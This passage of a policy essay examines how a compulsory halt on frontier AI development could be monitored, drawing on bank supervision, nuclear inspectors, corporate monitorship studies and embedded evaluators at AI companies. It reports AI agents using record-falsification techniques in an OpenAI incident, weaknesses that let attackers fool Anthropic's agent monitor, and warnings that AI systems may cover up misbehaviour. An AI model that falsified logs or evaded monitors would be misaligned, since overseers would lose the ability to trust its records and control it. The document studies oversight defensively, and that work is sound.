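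Smaller changes in supervision have had similar effects. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, found that banks whose regulator closed its nearby field office paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) adds that these banks' failure rates rose two to three years after the closure, and that the effects were stronger where the examiners' drive became longer. *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, found larger loan losses and more failures in 2008–09 among banks that had lost their local regulatory office.

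How often examiners visit also seems to matter. American regulators must examine banks above certain size thresholds more often. In a 2014 working paper, Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu compared banks just above and just below these thresholds and found that more frequent examinations reduced loan losses and raised profits.

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser estimated the effect of closer supervision by studying the largest banks in each Fed district, which get extra attention even if they would be mid-sized in another district. Their loans were less risky than those of matched banks, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is encouraging about the cost of supervision, although these banks, unlike a halted AI developer, were not barred from their most profitable work.

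Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that supervisors anticipated most bank failures with high accuracy. They also compared stricter and more lenient supervision during the 2008 financial crisis and found that stricter supervisors made banks admit more losses, closed failing banks sooner and saved the insurance fund money, though lending could shrink as a result.

### Capture and the New York Fed

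Regulatory capture happens when supervisors come to share the outlook of the firms they supervise. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a Columbia professor and former banker, to examine why the bank's supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. Beim's report described examiners who deferred to banks, waited for consensus and were afraid to speak up. According to CU Times' *N.Y. Fed Report Stirs Corporate CU Failures* (2014), one examiner had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

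Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge the banks. The New York Fed reorganised its supervision and hired new specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman lacked a proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and dismissed her after seven months. She sued and lost on a legal point. She had also secretly recorded meetings, and in 2014 ProPublica and NPR used the recordings to argue that the culture Beim described had survived. The New York Fed strongly denied it. At a U.S. Senate hearing that November (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), the subcommittee's chairman said troubling reports suggested a return to "business as usual".

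One possible remedy was to move examiners out of the banks. According to American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site*, the OCC planned to leave only a few in place but dropped the idea in 2017 after a change of leadership. The New York Fed intended to move most of its roughly 200 in-house examiners to its own offices, but by then only a handful had moved. In *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), GAO, which audits for Congress, still thought the OCC could do more to address the risk of capture.

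Studies of closed field offices found that banks took more risk when their supervisors were further away, which is evidence against simply moving examiners away. But those studies mostly cover smaller banks and long distances, and an examiner who works across town from Goldman Sachs can still visit every day. For a halt, the sensible compromise is probably to keep the inspectors on site and put the second team of log readers somewhere else.

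Tarullo is not convinced that capture explains much. Banks have good reason to hire rigorous examiners over compliant ones, and some research on examiners' careers suggests that banks hire them for their knowledge of the rules. The law also requires senior examiners to wait a year before joining a bank they recently supervised.

Regular rotation is the standard defence at nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American reactors since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each operating site, and its long-standing rules require them to move on after at most seven years. The plant must give them office space and the same immediate access that its own employees have, and it may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. The plant's owner pays for this through the Commission's fees. Inspectors had this access at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while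 leaking acid ate through some six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, yet nobody found the hole until 2002. A drawback of rotation is that each new inspector needs time to learn the plant. At an AI developer, where the equipment and methods change every few months, two or three years would probably be a better limit than seven.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Supervisors who are independent, well informed and worried can still fail to act. Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and quadrupled in size within a few years. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with roughly 45% across the industry. It had invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. It also had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

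The Fed's examiners had noticed some of this. In November 2021 they sent the bank six findings on how it managed liquidity, its ability to pay depositors on demand. In July 2022 the bank fell short of a new liquidity requirement, and the supervisors seem to have accepted the managers' argument that the shortfall was only operational. When its models produced unwelcome results, the bank changed their assumptions. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning, yet the examiners took no tough action.

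By August 2022 the supervisors were planning a memorandum of understanding, one of the milder steps available to them. They still had not issued it when the bank failed the following March. By then they had spent 16 months on the problem, and 31 supervisory findings were still open. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

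The examiners also concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to how much liquidity it had, and they underestimated the danger from rising interest rates. Official reviews don't settle whether the delay happened because the examiners were too patient or because their superiors demanded too much proof. Tarullo adds that such reviews cover only banks that failed, so the public rarely hears of a disaster that an examiner prevented.

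Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, was more active at Credit Suisse but did not succeed either. By its own account, it carried out 108 on-site reviews there between 2018 and 2022 and made 382 demands for action, 113 of them about risks it rated high or critical. It also brought formal enforcement proceedings. But FINMA had no power to fine the bank and usually kept its criticism private. Customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022, and in March 2023 the government arranged for UBS to rescue the bank. A parliamentary inquiry later criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements and judged its supervision only partly effective.

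More visits would probably have done little for FINMA, which already had hundreds of unanswered or partly answered demands. It needed a next step that would hurt the bank more than ignoring the previous one had. Under a halt, one such step would be to automatically shut down any cluster the monitor can no longer see into.

A custodian could act without waiting for a reluctant firm to respond, but someone still has to decide to appoint one. At both banks, the people with authority to intervene had plenty of warnings and kept postponing the decision. If takeover is the only serious sanction, officials may wait longer to use it.

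Tarullo blames much of this on how agencies manage examiners. Senior officials cannot observe what hundreds of examiners do, so they issue priorities, which gradually turn into a checklist. An examiner who completes the checklist is fairly safe even if the bank fails for some other reason. But an examiner who pursues a concern that isn't on the list may be rebuffed by superiors, and the bank may then stop listening to that examiner. Supervisors have told Tarullo that a bank failure seems unlikely and distant, while the effects on their careers are immediate. The same habits lead supervisors to complain about minor paperwork, so they can annoy a bank while missing its worst problem.

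Politicians also press regulators to be lenient in good years. In 2006 regulators proposed stricter guidance on commercial property loans, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. Over 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many with heavy losses on such loans. After two years without a disaster, a halt on AI development would attract similar complaints, especially if the forbidden models looked profitable.

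Checklists should work better for a halt than for a bank, because a halt order can list the jobs that need approval, whereas nobody can list every way a bank might fail. To catch the small-scale research that no list will capture, inspectors should have some unassigned hours each week and a way to report odd findings without first persuading their manager.

### The fight over supervision since 2025

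On 29 October 2025 the Fed's leaders sent staff a memo that sharply limited how closely examiners could scrutinise banks, according to Smith and Cowley (2025) of the *New York Times*. The next day Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced a 30% staff cut in the supervision division.

The criteria for criticising a bank also became narrower. Bowman told examiners to focus more on material financial risks and less on processes and documentation. That October the OCC and FDIC proposed to define an unsafe practice, in general, as one likely to materially harm a bank's finances. Under a revised Fed system, a large bank can now count as well managed even if its governance and controls are deficient. The Fed also told banks to notify senior officials of examiners who ignored the new standards, according to the Miami Herald. In October 2026 Bowman reorganised supervision into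 five regions and planned to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*).

The reformers have a reasonable case. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank spent too much time on process. Bowman commissioned a new review of the bank's failure, and she sees its early results as support for changing how supervisors report problems, according to Campbell (2026) in *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*. Banks also have reason to complain about delays. An inspector general found that Fed staff took several months to update their records after banks had fixed a problem, Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*.

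In *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* (2026), Amit Seru, a finance professor at Stanford, agrees that the ratings system is old, that compliance weighs heavily on small banks and that supervisors now have much better data. But Seru's research found that examiners' judgements of management help predict later falls in earnings and asset quality, which balance sheets often miss. Seru also objects to loosening capital requirements and supervision together, because each protects against failures of the other.

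Tarullo concedes that examiners sometimes overreach but calls the exclusive focus on material financial risk "badly misguided". Silicon Valley Bank reported capital well above the minimum, so an examiner who trusted the headline figures would have seen little to criticise. The critics seem to have the stronger argument. The reformers are right that supervisors looked at the wrong things, but the bank also failed because its supervisors were slow to escalate, and requiring stronger grounds for criticism is likely to make them slower.

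The Supreme Court has made it easier for the White House to control supervisors. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, it struck down the law that stopped presidents from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the reasoning to apply to the OCC and FDIC, though probably not to the Fed.

Throughout these changes, examiners kept their statutory right to enter any bank and read its books. The supervisors of a halted AI developer could likewise lose a third of their colleagues in an afternoon while keeping all their statutory powers. Congress could guard against that by setting a minimum number of inspectors by law and requiring them to report to a court as well as to their agency. A custodian appointed by an agency would be open to the same political pressure, while one appointed by a judge would be harder to call off.

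## Placing outsiders inside an AI developer

Unlike bank examiners, embedded evaluators at AI companies have no statutory right of entry. Embedding has still grown, from one METR employee working on Anthropic's systems in March 2026 to a resident team of six by October.

### The first assessments

Before 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a model over the internet, much as a paying customer would use it. They could measure what the model could do, but they learned little about how the company used it internally or what would stop it from causing harm there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the think tank GovAI, describes the first two attempts to learn more about both. The table adds two later attempts.

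| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, published in October | Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One, from METR | A few, from METR and Redwood Research | One from each | Six, from METR |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site | Three weeks | Ongoing |
| Task | Attack part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents | Study how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident | Attack the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents | Assess risks and publish the results |
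| Main limit | Covered only some systems | No direct access to the model or the infrastructure data | Covered only monitoring | Anthropic can redact the reports |

In the March assessment, METR found several weaknesses in the monitoring system that Anthropic had not known about. Some were gaps in the activity it covered, and others made it easier for an attacker to fool. METR thought one would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems.

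The OpenAI investigation was harder. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, planned two days on site and needed six. They could not question the model involved, so they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They had to ask OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts than it first supplied. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records, and found that agents had used techniques for falsifying the record in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

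These assessments are good evidence that a skilled outsider can find serious problems within weeks. They are weaker evidence that an outsider could catch a company breaking a halt, because in March Anthropic had invited METR to look for flaws and benefited from every one it found. A company that had secretly started a training run would cooperate less.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

Amodei's September essay set out a three-step plan to slow AI development: embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. The first step was the only one Anthropic could take alone, and Amodei called it the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

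Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Of the two promises, Charnock and colleagues describe only Amodei's as a commitment to an ongoing arrangement. At the end of the month, Anthropic and OpenAI were among six companies that signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

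Anthropic was the first AI developer to place outsiders inside the company. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

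METR's list of its work up to early November shows one later embedded project at OpenAI, the three-week test of the company's monitoring, which found a number of new weaknesses. That assessment also had an end date, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are supposed to stay.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. Under the new terms, which applied to two reviews published on 5 November, METR had much wider access, and Anthropic could redact text but not block publication.

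In one of these, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic had told the public with what METR read in private. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

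A halt monitor would likewise need to compare a company's public statements with its private records and report any difference. But METR's doubts about the July models did not reach the public until 113 days after 15 July, and most readers had to take its reasoning on trust. In the companion review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is respectable and would apply equally to many of the records behind a halt, so a halt order should give the judge the monitor's full report and allow redactions only in the public version.

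### Checking Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He said that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams working on stronger models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

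The delay is in effect a small voluntary halt, so checking it would be good practice for checking a compulsory one. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's computing and staff records could verify some parts of the announcement much more confidently than others.

| Anthropic's statement | Records to check | What they would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining will not start before January | Computing-job logs, chip reservations, power use | Almost everything, if the list of clusters is complete |
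| The run had been due to start in November | Plans, reservations and staff messages from before the decision | That a plan existed, but not that Anthropic would have kept to it |
| More than 100 technical staff are moving | Team lists, code changes | Who moved, but not how much research slowed |
| New models wait 14 days before helping to improve future ones | Usage logs for each new model | Almost everything, if the logs include use by AI agents |
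| No incident prompted the delay | Incident files, interviews | That nobody had recorded one |
| Training will meet a higher safety standard | The written standard, test results | Little, unless the standard included numbers fixed in advance |

The easiest statement for an evaluator to verify is that the large pretraining run has not begun, but that statement is fairly narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay covers pretraining but not the rest of Anthropic's research and development. Researchers could use the extra weeks to improve the run's design while the evaluator truthfully confirmed that it had not begun. The resulting model might then be stronger than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

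Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore has a reason to start early if a rival pulls ahead in December. An evaluator with access to the job logs would probably notice an early start within a day or two, and could then tell the company's safety staff and try to publish the finding. But Anthropic says it cannot publicly share computing and training information, and it might want to redact the start date.

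The company could remove that problem with almost no downside by agreeing now to let METR publish one sentence a week saying whether pretraining has begun, with nobody able to redact it. Amodei has already told rivals anything they could learn from it.

Amodei's second essay proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still rejects a general stop, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An evaluator could not verify that promise in advance, because it depends on what the company's leaders come to believe.

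### Conditions for access and publication

Charnock and colleagues organise the choices for an embedded assessment around seven questions. Their recommendations address the dangers of a company's own use of AI. They mention checking promises to slow down, but only as a possible later use. The last column of the table adapts their scheme to a compulsory halt.

| Question | Options they discuss | Their recommendation | Under a halt |
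|---|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on those agents; model alignment | All three at least | Computing jobs and AI-run research first |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of comparable employees | The same, plus logs copied directly from the source |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously | Until the court lifts the halt |
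| When do they look? | When the company chooses, at intervals, after an event, or unannounced | All the time, with special investigations after incidents | The same, plus unannounced site visits |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree them in advance | Write them into the order |
| What do they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter | Weekly facts for the public and full reports for the judge |
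| Where do serious concerns go? | Nowhere formal, a senior employee, the board, or government | A senior employee, then the board, and later government | The judge, at the same time as the company |

Two of the recommendations deserve wider use. A company that refuses a request for information should give the evaluators a specific reason. After each report, the company should publish which recommendations it will adopt and then report its progress. Siemens's monitor operated without that kind of publicity, which is partly why outsiders took so long to learn that the company had kept its exemption for resellers.

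Escalation is the weakest part of the scheme when the goal is to keep a developer halted. Serious concerns would go to a body within the company's own governance, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. That is reasonable when the company has overlooked something, but not when its leaders or board approved a forbidden run. Charnock and colleagues do expect the most serious unresolved concerns to reach a government body as the practice matures.

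The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from 18 September with more than 100 signatories, concentrates on whether anyone should believe the evaluators. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators control what they write. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on the findings.
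- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can go directly to the board. Companies may redact only for a limited time, to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
- Companies do not retaliate against unwelcome findings, through lawsuits or otherwise, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
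- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

Private interviews would have been an improvement at Volkswagen, where the company's coordination staff attended every one. Anthropic's arrangement meets some of these conditions better than others. Anthropic has brought in several organisations, but Accenture has had a large commercial partnership with it since 2025, which seems to conflict with the ban on other significant business.

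None of the five conditions stops a company from ending the arrangement or lets an evaluator block anything. The signatories call embedded evaluation a complement to other kinds of oversight, so they may not have meant it to restrain a company on its own.

### Evaluators without the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues think this missing power is the main defect. They define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. The ability to warn, audit or publish does not count as control. They also expect an independent supervisor not to be paid by the company or answer to it, even when working in its building. By that standard, today's evaluators fall short in three ways.

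Anthropic has more leverage over METR through access than through money. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies supply access and model usage. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so Anthropic could not bankrupt it by cancelling a contract. But Anthropic could still end METR's access, which embedded work requires.

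METR also lacks an escalation ladder. It can raise concerns with the company and then publish them, but if the company ignores both steps, nothing more serious follows automatically. Finally, METR has no authority to order a stop.

Defenders of the current arrangement often argue that access and publication have to come first, and that companies can provide both without waiting for a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues largely accept this. They examined fifty older safeguards and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. They therefore ask companies, for now, only to publish who holds each power, how many decisions changed after a challenge, and whether anyone has ever tested the stop. A contract that gives an outsider the power to stop work would come next, followed by a law.

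In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gives a stronger reason to start with publication. Companies rarely make standard claims about risk that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. It is therefore too early to talk about verifying and auditing, and the evidence has to become public before anyone can develop good standards.

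This argument is convincing for risk assessments. In METR's October assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. The argument is much less convincing for a halt, because an evaluator doesn't need a mature science of alignment to find out whether a training run has passed 10²⁴ operations.

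The short record so far supports starting with publication but gives little reason to stop there. Publication let METR contradict Anthropic, which it could not have done if the company had kept its veto. But no fixed consequence followed. Anthropic announced its delay 25 days later, but Amodei did not attribute it to METR's findings, and the two may be unrelated. Publishing a breach is much more useful when a judge can act on it, because under a voluntary halt the company would suffer some embarrassment but could keep training.

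A company could give its evaluators real power by contract within weeks, without new legislation. It could set up its clusters so that any job above an agreed size needs approval from METR as well as from its own staff, and promise 90 days' public notice before removing that requirement. The company could still break the contract by switching the requirement off without notice, but the evaluators would see it do so, and it could not pretend to have misunderstood the rules.

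### The case for permanent oversight

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the American government to make outside evaluators a permanent presence inside AI companies. A few of them would join each company's internal messaging, eat in its cafeteria, read its logs and ask to speak to executives at any time. Leicht wants them to supervise the company as a whole because many of the worst risks come from decisions made long before there is a finished model to test, such as how to set up a training run.

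Leicht prefers independent organisations to government officials for several reasons. The government has too few experts, and its departments are fighting over who controls AI policy. An evaluator outside government could work for whichever department won. AI researchers already know and trust these organisations, but Leicht predicts that a safety team would stop talking if officials from the National Security Agency joined it. Independent evaluators also keep some distance between politicians and private companies.

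The White House could begin by telling companies what it wanted. If something looked wrong, an official would call the chief executive and ask for the evaluators to investigate. Leicht dislikes governing this way and would prefer a law, but doubts Congress will pass one in time. Formal agreements between the government and evaluators could follow, then an industry body that sets standards, and finally legislation.

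This would bring evaluators in sooner than the SAFE AI Act draft, most of which would not take effect for 18 months, but it would be a poor basis for a halt. The "red button" that evaluators would have in Leicht's plan would only alert an official, who would still have to decide what to do. A new president, or the same president persuaded by an investor, could also end the halt with another telephone call.

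### Independence from the companies

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

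In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its reliance on good relations with companies affected its work. For this reason, it let companies leave the exercise quietly and objected to relatively few redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and did not think very relevant.

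The November reviews are some evidence against Gyges, because an organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic probably would not have told the public that the company might have crossed a warning threshold. But Gyges is right that enforcement should not depend on goodwill. Someone monitoring a halt who needs the company's permission to return next month will be tempted to let a questionable computing job pass.

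Leicht agrees that evaluators could become captured, but thinks the danger is greater while companies can choose whether to admit them, because evaluators then have more reason to be friendly. A government requirement to grant access would seem to reduce that pressure, but it wouldn't prevent friendships, so a halt order should also require evaluators to disclose personal ties and rotate between companies.

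### Secrets, staff and the use of AI to read records

Companies worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to a rival. An evaluator who works in the building will overhear things, and Charnock and colleagues concede that this makes it harder for the company to control what the evaluator learns. Their remedies include company-owned laptops, limits on what leaves the site, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They suggest that an evaluator under strong enough restrictions might pose less risk than an employee who can move straight to a rival.

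METR already restricts access to confidential information through six levels of secrecy, which it described in a February post (METR, 2026). The strictest level limits details of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a codename. However, METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March, and in May had tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive. Working on site should reduce the risk of theft from METR's systems, because the most valuable records never have to leave the developer's own machines.

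Evaluators' notes can also create legal trouble. In 2020 a court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies that volunteer for scrutiny may face lawsuits that less open rivals avoid. A compulsory halt would remove that unfairness among the companies it covered.

Qualified people are also scarce. Leicht thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research not far behind. If each of the five companies named in the San Francisco lawsuit needed a team as large as those the Federal Reserve assigned to big banks, evaluators would have to find 75 to 100 people. METR has six people at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators will have to take staff from other work, such as testing models before release. A custodian would face the same shortage and would also need people to run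 the business.

Evaluators partly make up for their small numbers by using AI to read the records. In their work at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, at a cost of about $400,000 in model usage. Reading the 1.2 million message-board entries at ten seconds each would have taken one person about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

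Random checks by people can measure how much the AI readers miss. If evaluators reread 300 randomly chosen entries that the AI marked as harmless and find no violations, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such entries contain one, assuming they recognise any violation they see. In a set of 1.2 million, though, 1% is 12,000 entries. To lower that limit to 120 entries, they would need to reread about 30,000 and again find none, which would take one person roughly two weeks at the same speed. That is feasible after an incident but too slow for a daily check on a halt.

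The records also need protection. METR warned in October that AI systems could start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to guard their logging tools as carefully as their most important security systems. To verify a halt, the evaluators should rely mainly on power meters and chip records that the company's AI agents cannot edit. They should also have models from at least two developers read the logs, since the halted company's own model is a poor choice for checking whether the company has stopped.

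## Testing whether monitored firms break fewer rules

The Siemens and Volkswagen cases can't show whether monitors work, because nobody knows how either company would have behaved without one. A firm that has just paid a huge penalty has other reasons to reform. A fair test would compare monitored firms with firms that got into similar trouble but did not have to take a monitor.

In *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023) collected 193 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements that publicly traded companies signed with the Justice Department between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor. The sample excludes guilty pleas, so it does not include the monitorships at Siemens and Volkswagen.

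The count of later offences comes from a database kept by the nonprofit Good Jobs First, which records penalties from 47 federal agencies. The database lists 8,820 violations by these firms between 2000 and 2019. About 37% concerned employment law and 25% the environment. Foreign bribery, the most common reason for the agreements, made up only 2%.

### Comparing firms with and without a monitor

The method, difference-in-differences, is the one Kandrac and Schlusche used to study the thrifts that lost their supervisors. Here it compares the change in rule-breaking at firms with monitors to the change at firms without them, so anything that affects both groups equally, such as the shock of being caught, cancels out.

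In the simplest version, violations at firms without a monitor rose by about 12% while their agreements were in force, compared with the years before the original offence ended and after adjusting for general trends. At firms with a monitor they fell by about 14%. Relative to the first group, the monitored firms therefore had:

(1 − 0.14) ÷ (1 + 0.12) = 0.77, or about 23% fewer violations

In versions of the analysis that controlled for other terms of the agreements, the reduction ranged from 18% to 25%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the agreements, which makes the comparison more believable.

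However, prosecutors were more likely to impose a monitor when the payment was large, the board had few independent directors or the company had not reported itself. Gallo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with groups that were more alike.

| Comparison | How they made the groups alike | Fewer violations with a monitor on site |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | Adjusted for size, debt, profits and similar measures | 18–25% |
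| Matching in bands | Compared firms in the same broad range of size, payment and board independence | 23–25% |
| Reweighting | Gave some firms more weight until the two groups had similar profiles | 25–32% |
| Matching by text | Paired firms whose agreements set similar compliance duties | 18–19% |

The text matching is the cleverest of these because it compares firms that have nearly the same written duties and differ mainly in whether an outsider checks them. Its results are also the least certain statistically. Gallo and colleagues calculated that unmeasured differences between the groups would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain away the main result.

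### What happened after the monitor left

Gallo and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups after the monitorship ended, and they conclude that firms went back to their old level of violations. They argue that this makes the monitor a more likely cause of the earlier improvement than a general reform of the company, which would probably have lasted.

The evidence that firms relapsed completely is weaker than the evidence that they improved at first, and some of the benefit may have lasted. In the simplest comparison, monitored firms still had about 9% fewer violations after the monitor left, but the margin of error runs from about 26% fewer to 12% more.

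The threat of prosecution also expires at about the time the monitor leaves. Monitored and unmonitored firms both faced that threat, but it may have worried the monitored firms more because their offences were generally worse. Any improvement during monitoring could therefore come from the monitor or from the threat of prosecution, so a halt order should keep both the monitor and the penalties in place until the halt is lifted.

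Gallo and colleagues also tried to find out how monitors reduce violations. They used software to measure how often executives talked about ethics and compliance in the unscripted part of calls with investors. The measure rose by 24% to 28% at monitored firms during the monitorship, and this rise statistically accounted for the fall in violations. Their estimate for the period after the monitor left is slightly higher but less certain, although they report that this improvement faded too. Talking about compliance is also only an indirect sign of practising it.

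Former prosecutors made up 72% of the monitors. After the monitorship, the ethics measure stayed higher at firms whose monitor had done the job before or had stayed longer. Neither factor had a significant effect on violations, but with only 59 monitored firms, a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

### Whether regulators were looking less

Recorded violations might also have fallen because other regulators scrutinized firms less once they knew a monitor was inside. Gallo and colleagues found no significant drop in Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspections at monitored firms.

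That is only partly reassuring. Among firms that the EPA inspected at least once, it made an estimated 23% or so fewer inspections during the monitorship. This estimate is too uncertain to count as a finding, but it is as large as the fall in violations that fewer inspections might help explain. The test also covers only one agency.

Monitors can also raise the number of penalties by uncovering offences that nobody else would have found. At the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, the monitor uncovered antitrust violations unrelated to the original case, and the chief executive lost his job. Monitoring's effect on conduct could therefore be larger or smaller than its effect on penalties.

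### The costs to the firm

Monitors' fees are usually secret. Gallo and colleagues estimate from press reports and conversations with lawyers that a monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million on average, or about 2% of the monitored firms' net income. One reportedly cost $130 million. The monitor's own time, at $1,500 to $2,000 an hour for 31 months of full-time work, would account for $8 million to $11 million of that average. Most of the rest goes to the monitor's team.

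Monitored firms spent less on research and development during the monitorship, relative to the other firms. Afterwards they applied for 43 fewer patents, and the estimated value of their patents was 56% lower. Gallo and colleagues suspect that managers had moved to safer projects. These results only just meet the loosest common standard of statistical significance, and companies with worse scandals may have been heading for a decline anyway.

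A halt is meant to stop some of an AI developer's research. The patent result suggests that permitted work, including safety research, could suffer too, and that managers might stay cautious after the halt ends. This is another reason to rule quickly on whether doubtful projects are allowed.

### Why an average reduction is the wrong standard

The average firm in the sample committed 46 violations over twenty years, and Gallo and colleagues translate their result into 8 to 12 fewer for a firm with a monitor. But the average monitorship lasted only 31 months. At the average rate, a firm would commit about six violations in that time, so a monitor would prevent one or two. The median firm committed only 20 violations over those twenty years.

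Reducing violations without ending them is a respectable result in ordinary enforcement, because a company that underpays its workers four times instead of five does less harm. A halt is different because the first forbidden training run may produce the model that the order was meant to prevent. The company can then copy that model, and nobody can reliably undo the copying.

Suppose a developer without a monitor would break the halt once on average before it ended, and that each breach is independent of the others. Then:

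chance of at least one breach = 1 − e^(−expected number of breaches)

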